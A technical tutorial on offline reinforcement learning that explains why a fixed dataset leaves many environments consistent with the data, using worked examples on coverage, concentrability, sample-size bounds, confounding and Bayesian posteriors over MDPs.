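# Why a fixed dataset does not determine the true environment in offline reinforcement learning, and what to do about it

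## The problem of learning to act from a fixed log

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent observes a state, picks an action, and receives a numerical reward along with the next state. The goal is to maximize total reward over time, so an action with a small immediate reward may still be the right one if it leads to larger rewards later. In the usual, online form, the agent learns by trial and error, repeatedly acting, recording what happened, and adjusting its behavior.

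In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot try actions and observe the results. It must learn a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, only from a log of decisions that someone else made earlier. This is attractive where trial and error would be too risky or expensive. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medicine as an example. Letting a half-trained policy treat patients would be unacceptable, but hospitals hold long treatment histories, in which the actions are the interventions that physicians chose. However, if physicians never gave a certain drug to patients in a certain condition, the log has no record of what the drug does for them, and more records of the same treatment choices would not add this information.

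### Definitions and notation

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP, $M = (S, A, T, r, \rho, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s, a)$ is the average reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent starts in a state drawn from the distribution $\rho$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37 per cent of an immediate one. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

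The true MDP, $M^*$, is the one that produced the log and in which the policy will act. In the usual statement of the problem, which Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also adopt, the agent knows $S$, $A$ and $\gamma$ and does not know $T$, $r$ or $\rho$. The other definitions are these:

- A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. A policy of this form is static, since it looks only at the current state. An adaptive policy $\pi(a \mid h_t)$ also uses $h_t$, the history of states, actions and rewards since deployment.
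- The expected discounted return of a policy is $J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$.
- The value function $V^\pi_M(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$ onwards. Its companion $Q^\pi_M(s, a)$ is the same quantity when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ after that.
- The occupancy measure $d^\pi_M(s, a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)$ is the share of its discounted time that the policy spends on a state-action pair.
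- The behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$, often unknown, chose the actions in the log.
- The log is $D = \{(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i)\}$, a fixed set of states, actions, rewards and next states. The count $n(s, a)$ of records for a pair is its coverage, and a pair with $n(s, a) = 0$ is uncovered.

The subscript $M$ matters, because the same policy can do well in one MDP and badly in another. The occupancy measure shows where the difference comes from:

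$$J_M(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} d^\pi_M(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

A policy's return comes from the rewards at the state-action pairs it visits. If it would spend much of its time on pairs missing from the data, its return depends on rewards the log doesn't contain.

### Why offline mistakes stay in place

Many reinforcement learning methods work by estimating $Q$, which obeys a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

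$$Q^\pi_M(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi_M(s').$$

The log supplies sample rewards and next states to put into the right-hand side for covered pairs, but not for uncovered ones. The agent still has a $Q$ value for each uncovered pair, which comes from its starting guess or from how its neural network extrapolates.

Suppose an agent's estimate of an action's value is too high. An online agent soon picks the action because it looks best, gets a disappointing reward, and lowers its estimate. An offline agent also prefers the action, but it gets no reward back during training, so the estimate stays high until someone deploys the policy. An estimate that is too low is a problem in both settings, though an online agent that occasionally explores may find the error. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the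 general point that offline training updates values only at the actions in a fixed dataset, so values can be arbitrarily wrong at actions far from those in the data.

Reusing old data is not a problem in itself. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, can learn from data stored from earlier policies, and its online version keeps adding new data. Levine and colleagues describe how to make it offline by filling the store with the log and collecting no new samples. The algorithm runs as before, but new samples no longer correct it.

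Part of the difficulty remains even when the log labels every recorded state with the best action. Levine and colleagues describe a result about imitation for this case, in which a policy trained on the labels errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on states like the recorded ones. Over $H$ steps, the best possible general bound on its expected number of mistakes is a constant plus $H^2\epsilon$. If the policy can instead collect states by acting and have those states labelled, the bound falls to a constant plus $H\epsilon$. Ignoring the constant, for 100 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, the bound is 100 mistakes in the first case and 1 in the second. The gap arises because one mistake can take the policy into states unlike any in the log, where the 1 per cent error rate no longer holds and the policy makes further mistakes.

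The problem is harder when the log omits the good actions altogether, because an offline algorithm cannot explore to find them. Levine and colleagues set this case aside, arguing that nothing can be done about it, and assume from then on that the log covers the high-reward parts of the environment well enough. This is a reasonable starting point for a tutorial, but it is a large assumption, and a practitioner whose log comes from cautious decision-makers has little reason to accept it.

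In offline RL, the agent is cut off from the environment only during training. Once deployed, the policy acts in the true MDP and observes the results, and an adaptive policy can use them to adjust its behavior. The classical formulation, as Ni, Jain and colleagues describe it, makes no use of this feedback because it treats the learned policy as a static, final rule.

### The two-route example

Suppose an agent makes the same trip repeatedly, each time taking either the main road or the side street. It earns a reward of 1 if it arrives on time and 0 otherwise. The log has 100 trips by the main road, 60 of them on time, and no trips by the side street. After deployment, the policy will make 20 trips.

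This is an MDP with one state, two actions, and two unknown on-time rates, $p_{\text{main}}$ and $p_{\text{side}}$. The number of trips is fixed, so we don't need to discount. We set $\gamma = 1$, and the return is the number of on-time arrivals, from 0 to 20. The occupancy measure reduces to the share of the 20 trips made by each route. Every logged action was "main road", so $n(\text{main}) = 100$ and $n(\text{side}) = 0$.

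The arithmetic also assumes that, given the route, each trip's outcome is independent of the others, and that neither rate changes between the log and the deployment. The second assumption rules out changes in the environment after data collection, which Ni, Jain and colleagues treat as a source of uncertainty separate from gaps in the log's coverage.

This example resembles two published ones. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) describes a driver whose log consists mostly of trips on big roads, with a few on side streets that might be quicker. That driver can turn back halfway if conditions are bad, whereas the agent here finds out only on arrival and so can change its choice only between trips. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) uses two slot-machine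 arms, where the log contains only pulls of one arm, which pays out half the time.

With only one state, the example has no transitions to learn, so it cannot show how small errors build up along a trajectory, as they do in the imitation result.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Anyone predicting the 20 trips faces two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates them by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who doesn't know Swahili might give even odds on both, but they could look up the word, while no amount of study would let them predict the coin toss. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness like the coin's, which remains even when the MDP is known. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, like not knowing what the word means, and in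 reinforcement learning it is uncertainty about which MDP is the true one.

Both kinds of uncertainty appear on the main road, and both can be quantified. The on-time rate estimated from the log is 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.05, so a policy that always takes the main road should arrive on time about 12 times in 20. The epistemic uncertainty, from not knowing the exact rate, shifts that expectation by roughly 1 trip either way. The aleatoric uncertainty, from luck, shifts the actual count by about 2.2 trips even if the rate is exactly 0.6. If the log were a hundred times longer, with 10,000 main-road trips, the epistemic part would shrink to about a tenth of a trip and the aleatoric part would stay at about 2.2. With either log, the expected count for a policy that always takes the side street could be anything from 0 to 20.

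Uncertainty about the side street does not fit the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark that "reducible" becomes blurry on closer inspection. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves a formal version of this remark with a small example. All the training data come from one location, where the labels are fair coin flips. At a second location, the label equals a hidden bit. More records from the first location do not reduce the uncertainty about the label at the second, but a single observation at the second removes all of it. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on which data one can collect. Young divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind removes, like the doubt about $p_{\text{main}}$, and a part that only data from elsewhere can remove, like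 the doubt about $p_{\text{side}}$.

Young also shows that when the data source rarely reaches the second location, the number of records needed grows in inverse proportion to how often it gets there. If the behaviour policy took the side street once in a thousand trips, a log of 100 trips would have about a 90 per cent chance of containing no side-street trips.

The distinction might not matter for a single trip. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report a standard Bayesian argument that someone who must decide now, and only once, can act on the overall probability and ignore where it came from. Over twenty trips, the distinction does matter. Suppose the agent gives the side street an even chance of getting it there on time. If that is because the street is known to work half the time, one late arrival carries no information about the next trip. If it is because the street is either always clear or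 always blocked, and the agent can't tell which, then taking it once shows what would happen on the other nineteen trips.

To put any probability on $p_{\text{side}}$, the agent needs something besides the log. The Bayesian approach starts with a prior, which gives each candidate MDP a probability before the agent sees any data. The agent multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability that the candidate would have produced the log, then rescales the results to sum to 1. By Bayes' rule, this gives the posterior over MDPs, which shifts probability toward candidates that made the log more likely. The data give no reason to prefer one MDP to another within the consistent set, the MDPs that agree with what the log shows about the covered pairs, so their relative probabilities depend only on the prior.

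### Origins

Van Hee (1978) credits Richard Bellman with the first attempts, around 1961, to put probabilities on unknown MDPs. Bellman saw that a decision problem with unknown transition probabilities becomes one with known probabilities if the state includes the agent's current beliefs. Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, worked out how observed transitions should change those beliefs, and Martin (1967) wrote a book on the subject, *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains*. Computation was the obstacle, since according to van Hee even Martin's examples with only two states and two actions took a great deal of computing time.

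Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, brought the approach into reinforcement learning under the name Bayes-adaptive MDP and used simulation to approximate solutions. The approach still required a lot of computation. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, count $|S|^t$ reachable combinations of state and belief after $t$ steps, which is nearly 10 million for 5 states and 10 steps.

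This work mostly assumed that the agent keeps collecting data. Van Hee proved that the posterior converges to a single environment under any strategy that visits every unknown part of the environment infinitely often. A log that leaves an action uncovered cannot meet that condition.

Learning from fixed data developed separately, as batch reinforcement learning, with methods from 2005 onwards that fitted value functions to a stored set of transitions. Levine and colleagues preferred the word "offline", since "batch" also describes the chunks of data used in an ordinary training loop. Ghosh and colleagues brought the two lines of work together in 2022, and Ni, Derman and colleagues credit them with pioneering the Bayesian treatment of offline data. Ghosh and colleagues started from the observation that a log does not, in general, identify the true MDP. When the behaviour policy reaches only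 some states or takes only some actions, many MDPs match on everything in the log but differ elsewhere.

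## Work out which environments the log leaves possible

How many MDPs fit a log depends on which state-action pairs it contains and how often. Take an MDP with four states and two actions, $a$ and $b$, and a log of 10,000 steps from a cautious decision-maker who almost always chose $a$:

| State | Records of $a$ | Records of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,988 | 12 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0 |
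| 4 | 1,000 | 0 |

The log covers the four pairs with action $a$ well and the pair $(1, b)$ thinly, but it does not cover $b$ in the other three states. If the decision-maker keeps acting the same way, a longer log will sharpen the estimates for $a$, slowly improve those for $(1, b)$, and add nothing about $b$ in the other states.

Whether coverage is thin or good depends on how precise an estimate the agent needs. If an action succeeds about half the time, the standard error of its estimated success rate is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 records and 14 points with 12. Twelve records are enough to tell a rate of 0.1 from 0.9, but they help little in telling 0.45 from 0.55.

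Some algorithms fix a threshold in advance. The algorithm in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) copies the behaviour policy at pairs with fewer records than the threshold and optimizes freely at the rest. One extra record at a pair can therefore be enough to lift every restriction on the policy there. A follow-up, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), criticizes this abrupt switch and instead allows small changes at uncertain pairs, up to a limit that depends on the estimated error.

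A count of zero can also mean either that the decision-maker never chooses $b$ in state 4 or that they choose it so rarely that it hasn't happened yet. If they chose it 0.3 per cent of the time, about 5 per cent of logs with 1,000 visits to state 4 would have no record of it. The zero in the table is therefore good evidence against rates much above 0.3 per cent, but not against lower ones. A longer log would eventually include $b$ in state 4 if the true rate is 0.1 per cent, but never if it is zero.

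Counting only works when states recur. If a state is a camera image or a list of continuous measurements, almost no state appears twice, and nearly every state-action pair is uncovered in the strict sense. The agent then has to assume that the environment behaves similarly in similar states.

### Why the likelihood is flat on uncovered pairs

The likelihood of a log under a candidate MDP $M$ is the probability that $M$ would have produced it. An MDP produces a log one step at a time, so the likelihood is a product:

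$$P(D \mid M) = \prod_{j} \rho_M(s^j_0) \prod_{i} \pi_\beta(a_i \mid s_i)\, R_M(r_i \mid s_i, a_i)\, T_M(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i).$$

The first product is over trajectories, each starting in state $s^j_0$, and the second is over records. $R_M(r \mid s, a)$ is the probability of reward $r$, and the mean reward is the $r(s,a)$ defined earlier. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) uses the same product without the reward term, because its rewards are a fixed function of the state and action.

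The behaviour policy's factors do not depend on $M$, so they cancel when an analyst compares two MDPs. Grouping the remaining factors by state-action pair gives

$$P(D \mid M) \;\propto\; \prod_{j} \rho_M(s^j_0) \prod_{(s,a):\, n(s,a) > 0}\;\; \prod_{i:\,(s_i,a_i)=(s,a)} R_M(r_i \mid s, a)\, T_M(s'_i \mid s, a).$$

An uncovered pair, such as $b$ in state 4, contributes no factors to this product. Two MDPs that have the same starting distribution and differ only in what $b$ does in state 4 therefore have the same likelihood. More records don't change this unless one of them is of $b$ in state 4. So all MDPs that differ only on uncovered pairs have the same likelihood, however long the log is.

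In the two-route example, the likelihood is

$$P(D \mid M) \propto p_{\text{main}}^{60}\,(1 - p_{\text{main}})^{40}.$$

The log's likelihood is about 7.5 times higher at $p_{\text{main}} = 0.6$ than at $p_{\text{main}} = 0.5$. With 10,000 trips and the same share on time, the ratio would be about $10^{87}$. The side street's rate does not appear in the formula, so each log's likelihood is the same at every value of $p_{\text{side}}$.

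Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove a related result about logs that nobody has collected yet. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how quickly data from one distribution reveal that they did not come from another. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. For two MDPs that differ only in their transition probabilities, and whose transitions do not change over time, the result is

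$$\mathrm{KL}(P_M, P_{M'}) = \sum_{s,a} \mathbb{E}_M[n(s,a)]\; \mathrm{KL}\big(T_M(\cdot \mid s,a),\, T_{M'}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big).$$

Each state-action pair adds to the sum its expected number of records multiplied by how much the two MDPs differ there. If the behaviour policy never visits the pairs where they differ, the sum is zero. The two MDPs then produce logs with the same distribution, and no statistical method can tell them apart better than guessing.

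The behaviour policy cancels only if its choices carry no information about the MDP beyond what the log records. This condition fails if physicians avoid a drug because they know it is harmful, since the drug's absence from the log is then evidence against it. An analyst needs a model of how the physicians decide to use this evidence, and a different model, such as one in which they might have avoided the drug because of its price, could lead to a different conclusion.

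### How large the consistent set is

With unlimited records of each covered pair, the log would fix the transition probabilities and average reward there exactly. The consistent set is then

$$\mathcal{C} = \{M : T_M(\cdot \mid s,a) = T^*(\cdot \mid s,a) \text{ and } r_M(s,a) = r^*(s,a) \text{ for every covered pair}\},$$

where $T^*$ and $r^*$ belong to the true MDP. With a finite log, the equalities become confidence ranges, which are narrow for the pairs with action $a$ in the table and wide for $(1, b)$.

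In the four-state example, four numbers describe each state-action pair. They are the average reward and three transition probabilities, since the probabilities of the four next states must sum to 1. The eight pairs therefore need 32 numbers, not counting the starting distribution. The log does not cover three of the pairs, so $3 \times (3 + 1) = 12$ of the 32 are free. The only limits are that each pair's three probabilities cannot be negative or sum to more than 1, and that rewards must stay within whatever range the analyst knows in advance.

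These free parameters can greatly change a policy's value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the largest possible return is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$. In one consistent MDP, $b$ earns 1 in state 4 and leaves the agent there, so a policy that always chooses $b$ in state 4 has a value of 10 in that state. In another, the transition is the same but $b$ earns 0, so the value is 0. Any value in between is also possible, and the 10,000 records of other pairs do not narrow the range.

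The range is smaller for a policy that tries $b$ once and then goes back to $a$. Suppose that always choosing $a$ is worth between 4 and 6, depending on the state. Trying $b$ once in state 4 is then worth at least $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$ and at most $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$, because $b$ leads to a state where the effect of $a$ is known. Trying $b$ once is therefore worth at most 2.4 less than always choosing $a$. The lower limit of 3.6 also applies to $b$'s optimal value, which assumes the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, but the upper limit on that value is still 10.

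This calculation relies on there being only four states. If $b$ could lead to a state missing from the log, the agent would have no known action to fall back on there, and the lower limit would return to 0.

The effect of an unknown reward also depends on how often the policy would collect it. If two MDPs differ only in the reward at one uncovered pair, the occupancy formula gives the difference in a policy's return:

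$$J_M(\pi) - J_{M'}(\pi) = \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\,\big(r_M(s,a) - r_{M'}(s,a)\big).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return of a policy that spends 1 per cent of its discounted time at the pair can vary by at most 0.1 out of 10. If the policy spends half its discounted time there, the return can vary by up to 5.

An agent can act well without identifying the true MDP if one policy is best in every MDP in the consistent set. If the main road were certain to be on time, the side street could not beat it, whatever its unknown on-time rate. With a main-road rate of 0.6, the side street is better in some consistent MDPs and worse in others, so choosing between the routes requires a prior or some other rule from outside the log.

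### How many records a thin pair needs

More data helps with a state-action pair that has few records, and a standard statistical argument gives a lower bound on how much is needed. Suppose an action succeeds either 45 or 55 per cent of the time. The agent must use $n$ independent records to decide which rate is true, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error in either case.

1. Consider all the sets of records that would lead the agent to answer "55 per cent". Together they must have a probability of at least 0.95 if the rate is 0.55 and at most 0.05 if it is 0.45. The two rates must therefore give some event probabilities that differ by at least 0.9. The largest such difference over all events is the total variation distance, TV.
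2. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits this distance: $\mathrm{TV} \le 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$. A TV of 0.9 therefore requires a KL divergence of at least $\ln 5 \approx 1.609$.
3. KL divergence adds up over independent records. One record contributes $0.1 \times \ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.0201$.
4. The number of records must be at least $1.609 / 0.0201 \approx 80.2$, which rounds up to 81.

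*A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) uses this kind of argument to find how many tosses it takes to recognise a biased coin. It also gives a slightly stronger form of the inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, which raises the minimum here to 83.

Both figures are lower bounds, and the agent needs considerably more records in practice. If it follows the natural rule of answering "55 per cent" when more than half the records are successes, it needs about 270 records to bring the error down to 5 per cent, by the normal approximation.

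If the behaviour policy takes the action once in 1,000 steps, collecting 81 records of it takes about 80,000 logged steps, and collecting 270 takes about 270,000. If the action is available only in a state that comes up once in ten steps, and the policy takes it once in 1,000 visits to that state, both figures are ten times higher.

The number of records required depends heavily on the size of the difference. Telling 0.495 from 0.505 takes at least 8,000 records, or about 8 million steps at one record per 1,000 steps. The permitted error has less effect, and lowering it from 5 to 1 per cent raises the minimum from 81 records to 161. Canonne prefers the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality because it captures this increase. The better-known Pinsker inequality also gives 81 records at 5 per cent, but its minimum never exceeds 100, however small the permitted error.

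The 12 records of $b$ in state 1 are far too few to tell the two rates apart. By the stronger inequality, any rule that uses them will be wrong more than a quarter of the time under at least one of the rates.

### Concentrability

Counts describe a log pair by pair. Theoretical work usually summarises coverage in one number, a concentrability coefficient, which compares the log with what a policy would visit. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability that a record in the log is of the pair $(s,a)$. The single-policy coefficient is

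$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where $d^\pi$ is the policy's occupancy measure in the true MDP. This is the discounted version of the definition that Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, use for episodes of fixed length.

The all-policy coefficient covers every policy and every time step $h$ at once. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, define it as a constant $C_{\text{all}}$ such that

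$$\frac{\Pr^\pi(s_h = s,\, a_h = a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C_{\text{all}} \quad \text{for all } \pi,\ h,\ s \text{ and } a.$$

If the driver in the two-route example takes the side street once in 1,000 trips, the coefficient is about 1 for the policy that always takes the main road and 1,000 for the policy that always takes the side street. The log gathers side-street records 1,000 times more slowly than the side-street policy would. The all-policy coefficient is therefore also 1,000. If the driver never takes the side street, the side-street policy's coefficient and the all-policy coefficient are both infinite. In the four-state example, a policy that spends 30 per cent of its discounted time at $(1, b)$ has a coefficient of at least $0.3 / 0.0012 = 250$, if the counts in the table match the long-run shares.

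With finitely many states and actions, a finite all-policy coefficient guarantees that every pair a policy can reach will eventually appear in the log. Unlimited data then identify the problem, as Foster and colleagues point out. But to meet this condition, the decision-maker must have tried every action in every reachable state, including actions that seemed dangerous or pointless. Liu and colleagues say that full coverage is rarely realistic. Much recent theory, including most guarantees for pessimism, requires only that the log cover an optimal policy $\pi^*$, so that $C^{\pi^*}$ is finite.

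The weaker condition is easier to meet but impossible to check from the log alone, because the optimal policy depends on the true MDP. Suppose again that the log contains only main-road trips, 60 per cent of them on time. The side street's true on-time rate could be 0.3 or 0.9 without changing this log. If it is 0.3, the main road is optimal and $C^{\pi^*} = 1$, the best possible value. If it is 0.9, the side street is optimal and $C^{\pi^*}$ is infinite.

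*Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) has a similar example, in which the log comes from one environment and the agent then learns by acting in another. The behaviour policy always pulls arm 3 of a slot machine. Arm 3 is the best arm in the log's environment, so the log covers the optimal policy there. In the agent's environment arm 1 is best, and the log contains no pulls of arms 1 or 2. The agent has to explore as if it had no log, however many times the log shows arm 3 being pulled.

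### When good coverage is still not enough

The flat-likelihood argument concerns facts that an agent can't learn from a log, however many records the log contains. In large state spaces, an agent can also fail because learning other facts would take an impractical number of records.

An agent facing billions of states cannot estimate each state-action pair separately, so it searches a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate value functions, such as those a given neural network can represent. The class is realisable if it contains $Q^*$, the value function of an optimal policy. In supervised learning, where the task is to predict labels, realisability means that the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions and does not depend on the number of possible inputs. Chen and Jiang (2019) conjectured that realisability and good coverage together are not enough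 for offline reinforcement learning.

Foster and colleagues proved the conjecture by constructing a family of MDPs with two actions and up to $S$ states. The all-policy coefficient is at most 16, so coverage is good by the strictest standard. The class $\mathcal{F}$ has only two functions, and it contains the value function of every policy. Even so, any algorithm that uses fewer than a constant times $S^{1/3}$ records loses a fixed fraction of the maximum possible return in at least one MDP of the family.

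For a billion states, $S^{1/3}$ is only 1,000, which is not much data. The result matters because the requirement grows with the number of states even when the coverage and the class of functions stay the same. If the states are camera images, there could easily be $10^{60}$ of them, and $S^{1/3}$ would then be $10^{20}$.

The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. Their log includes states that no policy can reach in the true MDP but that some can reach in other MDPs of the family. These records create spurious correlations between reachable and unreachable states, which leave the agent unsure how the environment behaves. Real logs may not contain unreachable states, so a second theorem considers only logs that some mixture of policies could have generated. The number of records must then grow either polynomially with the number of states or exponentially with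 the concentrability coefficient or the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

In both theorems, a long enough log would be enough to identify the true MDP. The theorems concern how long the log must be, not whether identification is possible.

Efficient learning becomes possible again under a stronger assumption called completeness. The Bellman update replaces a value function $f$ with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted best value of $f$ at the next state. A class $\mathcal{F}$ is complete if updating any function in it gives a function that is also in it. With completeness and a finite all-policy coefficient, the number of records needed depends on the logarithm of the size of $\mathcal{F}$ and not on the number of states. But adding a single function to $\mathcal{F}$ can make it incomplete.

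Liu and colleagues asked in February 2026 whether realisability and completeness are enough when the log covers only an optimal policy. They proved that they are not. Their construction has three stages:

- At the start, the agent chooses $u$ or $v$. One of them pays 1 with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and leads to a random state in a large group $W_A$. The other pays 1 with the slightly higher probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \Delta$ and leads to a random state in an equally large group $W_B$.
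- In the middle, the agent has no choice. States in $W_A$ lead to a final state $s_A$, and states in $W_B$ lead to a final state $s_B$.
- At the end, the agent chooses $x$, $y$ or $z$. Action $z$ pays 1 at $s_B$ and 0 at $s_A$. At $s_A$, one of $x$ and $y$ pays 1 and the other pays −2. At $s_B$, one of them pays 0 and the other −2.

The log contains $u$ and $v$ equally often, but $z$ is the only final action it contains. The optimal policy takes the first action with the higher reward and then chooses $z$ at $s_B$, so the log covers this policy well, with a coverage coefficient of 2.

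Swapping the rewards of $x$ and $y$ gives a different MDP with the same distribution of logs, so no amount of data will show which of the two actions is harmful. Picking one of them at random at $s_A$ earns −0.5 on average. The agent should therefore choose $z$ at the end. It benefits from $z$ only at $s_B$, so it has to find out whether $u$ or $v$ leads there.

The agent can find this out by comparing the rewards of $u$ and $v$, which takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ records, or by finding a middle state that appears in one record as the result of $u$ or $v$ and in another as the state before $s_A$ or $s_B$. Because the log consists of separate transitions rather than whole trajectories, such matches happen only by chance, and finding one takes on the order of $\sqrt{|S|}$ records. With $\Delta = 0.01$ and at least 100 million states, both methods take something like 10,000 records. Logging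 whole trajectories does not remove the difficulty, because a version of the construction with longer episodes gives a similar bound.

Knowing the optimal value function barely helps. A fully informed agent could earn 1 from either final state, by choosing $z$ at $s_B$ or the right one of $x$ and $y$ at $s_A$, so $Q^*$ gives every middle state the same value, and the values of $u$ and $v$ differ by only a negligible $\Delta$. But an agent that can't tell $x$ from $y$ can safely earn only 0 at $s_A$, so the wrong first action reduces the return it can safely earn by $1 + \Delta$, about two-thirds of the achievable return.

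With enough data, the agent learns where $u$ and $v$ lead, and it can then act optimally even though no amount of data will show which of $x$ and $y$ is harmful. Liu and colleagues list extra conditions that restore efficient learning, such as a large enough gap in value between the best and second-best actions. That condition rules out the near-tie between $u$ and $v$ that the construction depends on.

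### Filling gaps by assumption

The values a neural network extrapolates to uncovered pairs depend on both the data and an assumption about how those pairs relate to the covered ones. The network's architecture and training determine that assumption, which the person who built the network may never have stated.

In the four-state example, suppose the agent assumes that $b$ has the same effects in every state. The 12 records of $b$ in state 1 then also provide noisy estimates for $b$ in states 2, 3 and 4, which removes all 12 free parameters. If the assumption is true, the agent has gained a lot from very little data. However, the log has no records of $b$ in those states, so the agent cannot use it to test the assumption. The assumption that $b$ works in state 1 and does nothing elsewhere would fit the log equally well and might lead to a different policy.

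A correct assumption can still be too weak to identify the best policy. Foster and colleagues describe a result by Amortila and colleagues (2020) about linear models, which compute the value of a state-action pair as a weighted sum of its features. In this setting, the optimal value function is linear, and the log covers every direction in the feature space, though not every state-action pair. Ordinary linear regression would recover the weights from such data. In reinforcement learning, however, the log may not identify the best policy, even with infinitely many records from an MDP with only two states.

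Agents in large environments need such assumptions, because without them the log covers almost no state-action pairs. Some of these assumptions are well supported by knowledge from outside the log. For example, an engineer may know from physics that a robot arm responds to a given force in much the same way anywhere in a room. There is no such support for assuming that a neural network's default predictions are right far from its training data. To see how much a policy depends on that assumption, one can train several different models that fit the log equally well and compare the resulting policies. If the policies differ, the log does not determine which one to choose. Agreement is only weak evidence that it does if the models share the same assumption.

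### Hidden confounding

Even full coverage does not identify the true MDP if there is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both the choice of action and what happens next. Suppose a log has thousands of trips by each route, but the driver took the side street only when the radio reported it clear, and nobody recorded the reports. The side street's on-time rate in the log describes clear days, so an agent that takes it every day will do worse. The behaviour policy's factors now depend on the hidden reports, so they no longer cancel out of the likelihood. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a slot-machine example in which two standard methods both estimate an action's average reward as 0, when it is really 0.4. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proves that two environments, each with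 its own behaviour policy, can produce identical distributions of data while the value of a new policy differs between them by $2\varepsilon H$. Here $H$ is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ grows with the strength of the confounding. For 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the difference is 4 out of a possible 20, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it. An analyst who assumes a limit on the hidden factor's influence can still calculate a range for the policy's value. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting the evaluation when that range is wide, unless the analyst collects further data that resolve the confounding. Caution about rarely tried actions does not solve this problem, since the misleading records may be plentiful. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends conservative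 training for gaps in coverage and a separate causal adjustment for confounding.

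## Turn a prior and the log into a posterior over environments

When a log leaves several MDPs possible, Bayes' rule gives each of them a probability:

$$P(M \mid D) = \frac{P(M)\,P(D \mid M)}{P(D)}.$$

Here $P(M)$ is the prior, $P(D \mid M)$ is the likelihood, and the denominator $P(D)$ is the likelihood averaged over the prior. Since $P(D)$ is the same for every MDP, Ghosh and colleagues leave it out and write $P(M \mid D) \propto P(M)\,P(D \mid M)$.

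Suppose an analyst considers only two on-time rates for the main road, 0.5 with prior probability 0.8 and 0.6 with prior probability 0.2. The log of 100 trips is about 7.5 times as likely at a rate of 0.6 as at 0.5. The posterior odds for 0.6 are therefore $0.2 \times 7.5 = 1.5$ to 0.8, or a probability of about 65 per cent.

The analyst usually doesn't know the behaviour policy either, so the full posterior covers both unknowns. Leaving out the starting states, it is

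$$P(M, \pi_\beta \mid D) \propto P(M, \pi_\beta)\,\prod_i \pi_\beta(a_i \mid s_i)\,\prod_i R_M(r_i \mid s_i,a_i)\,T_M(s'_i \mid s_i,a_i).$$

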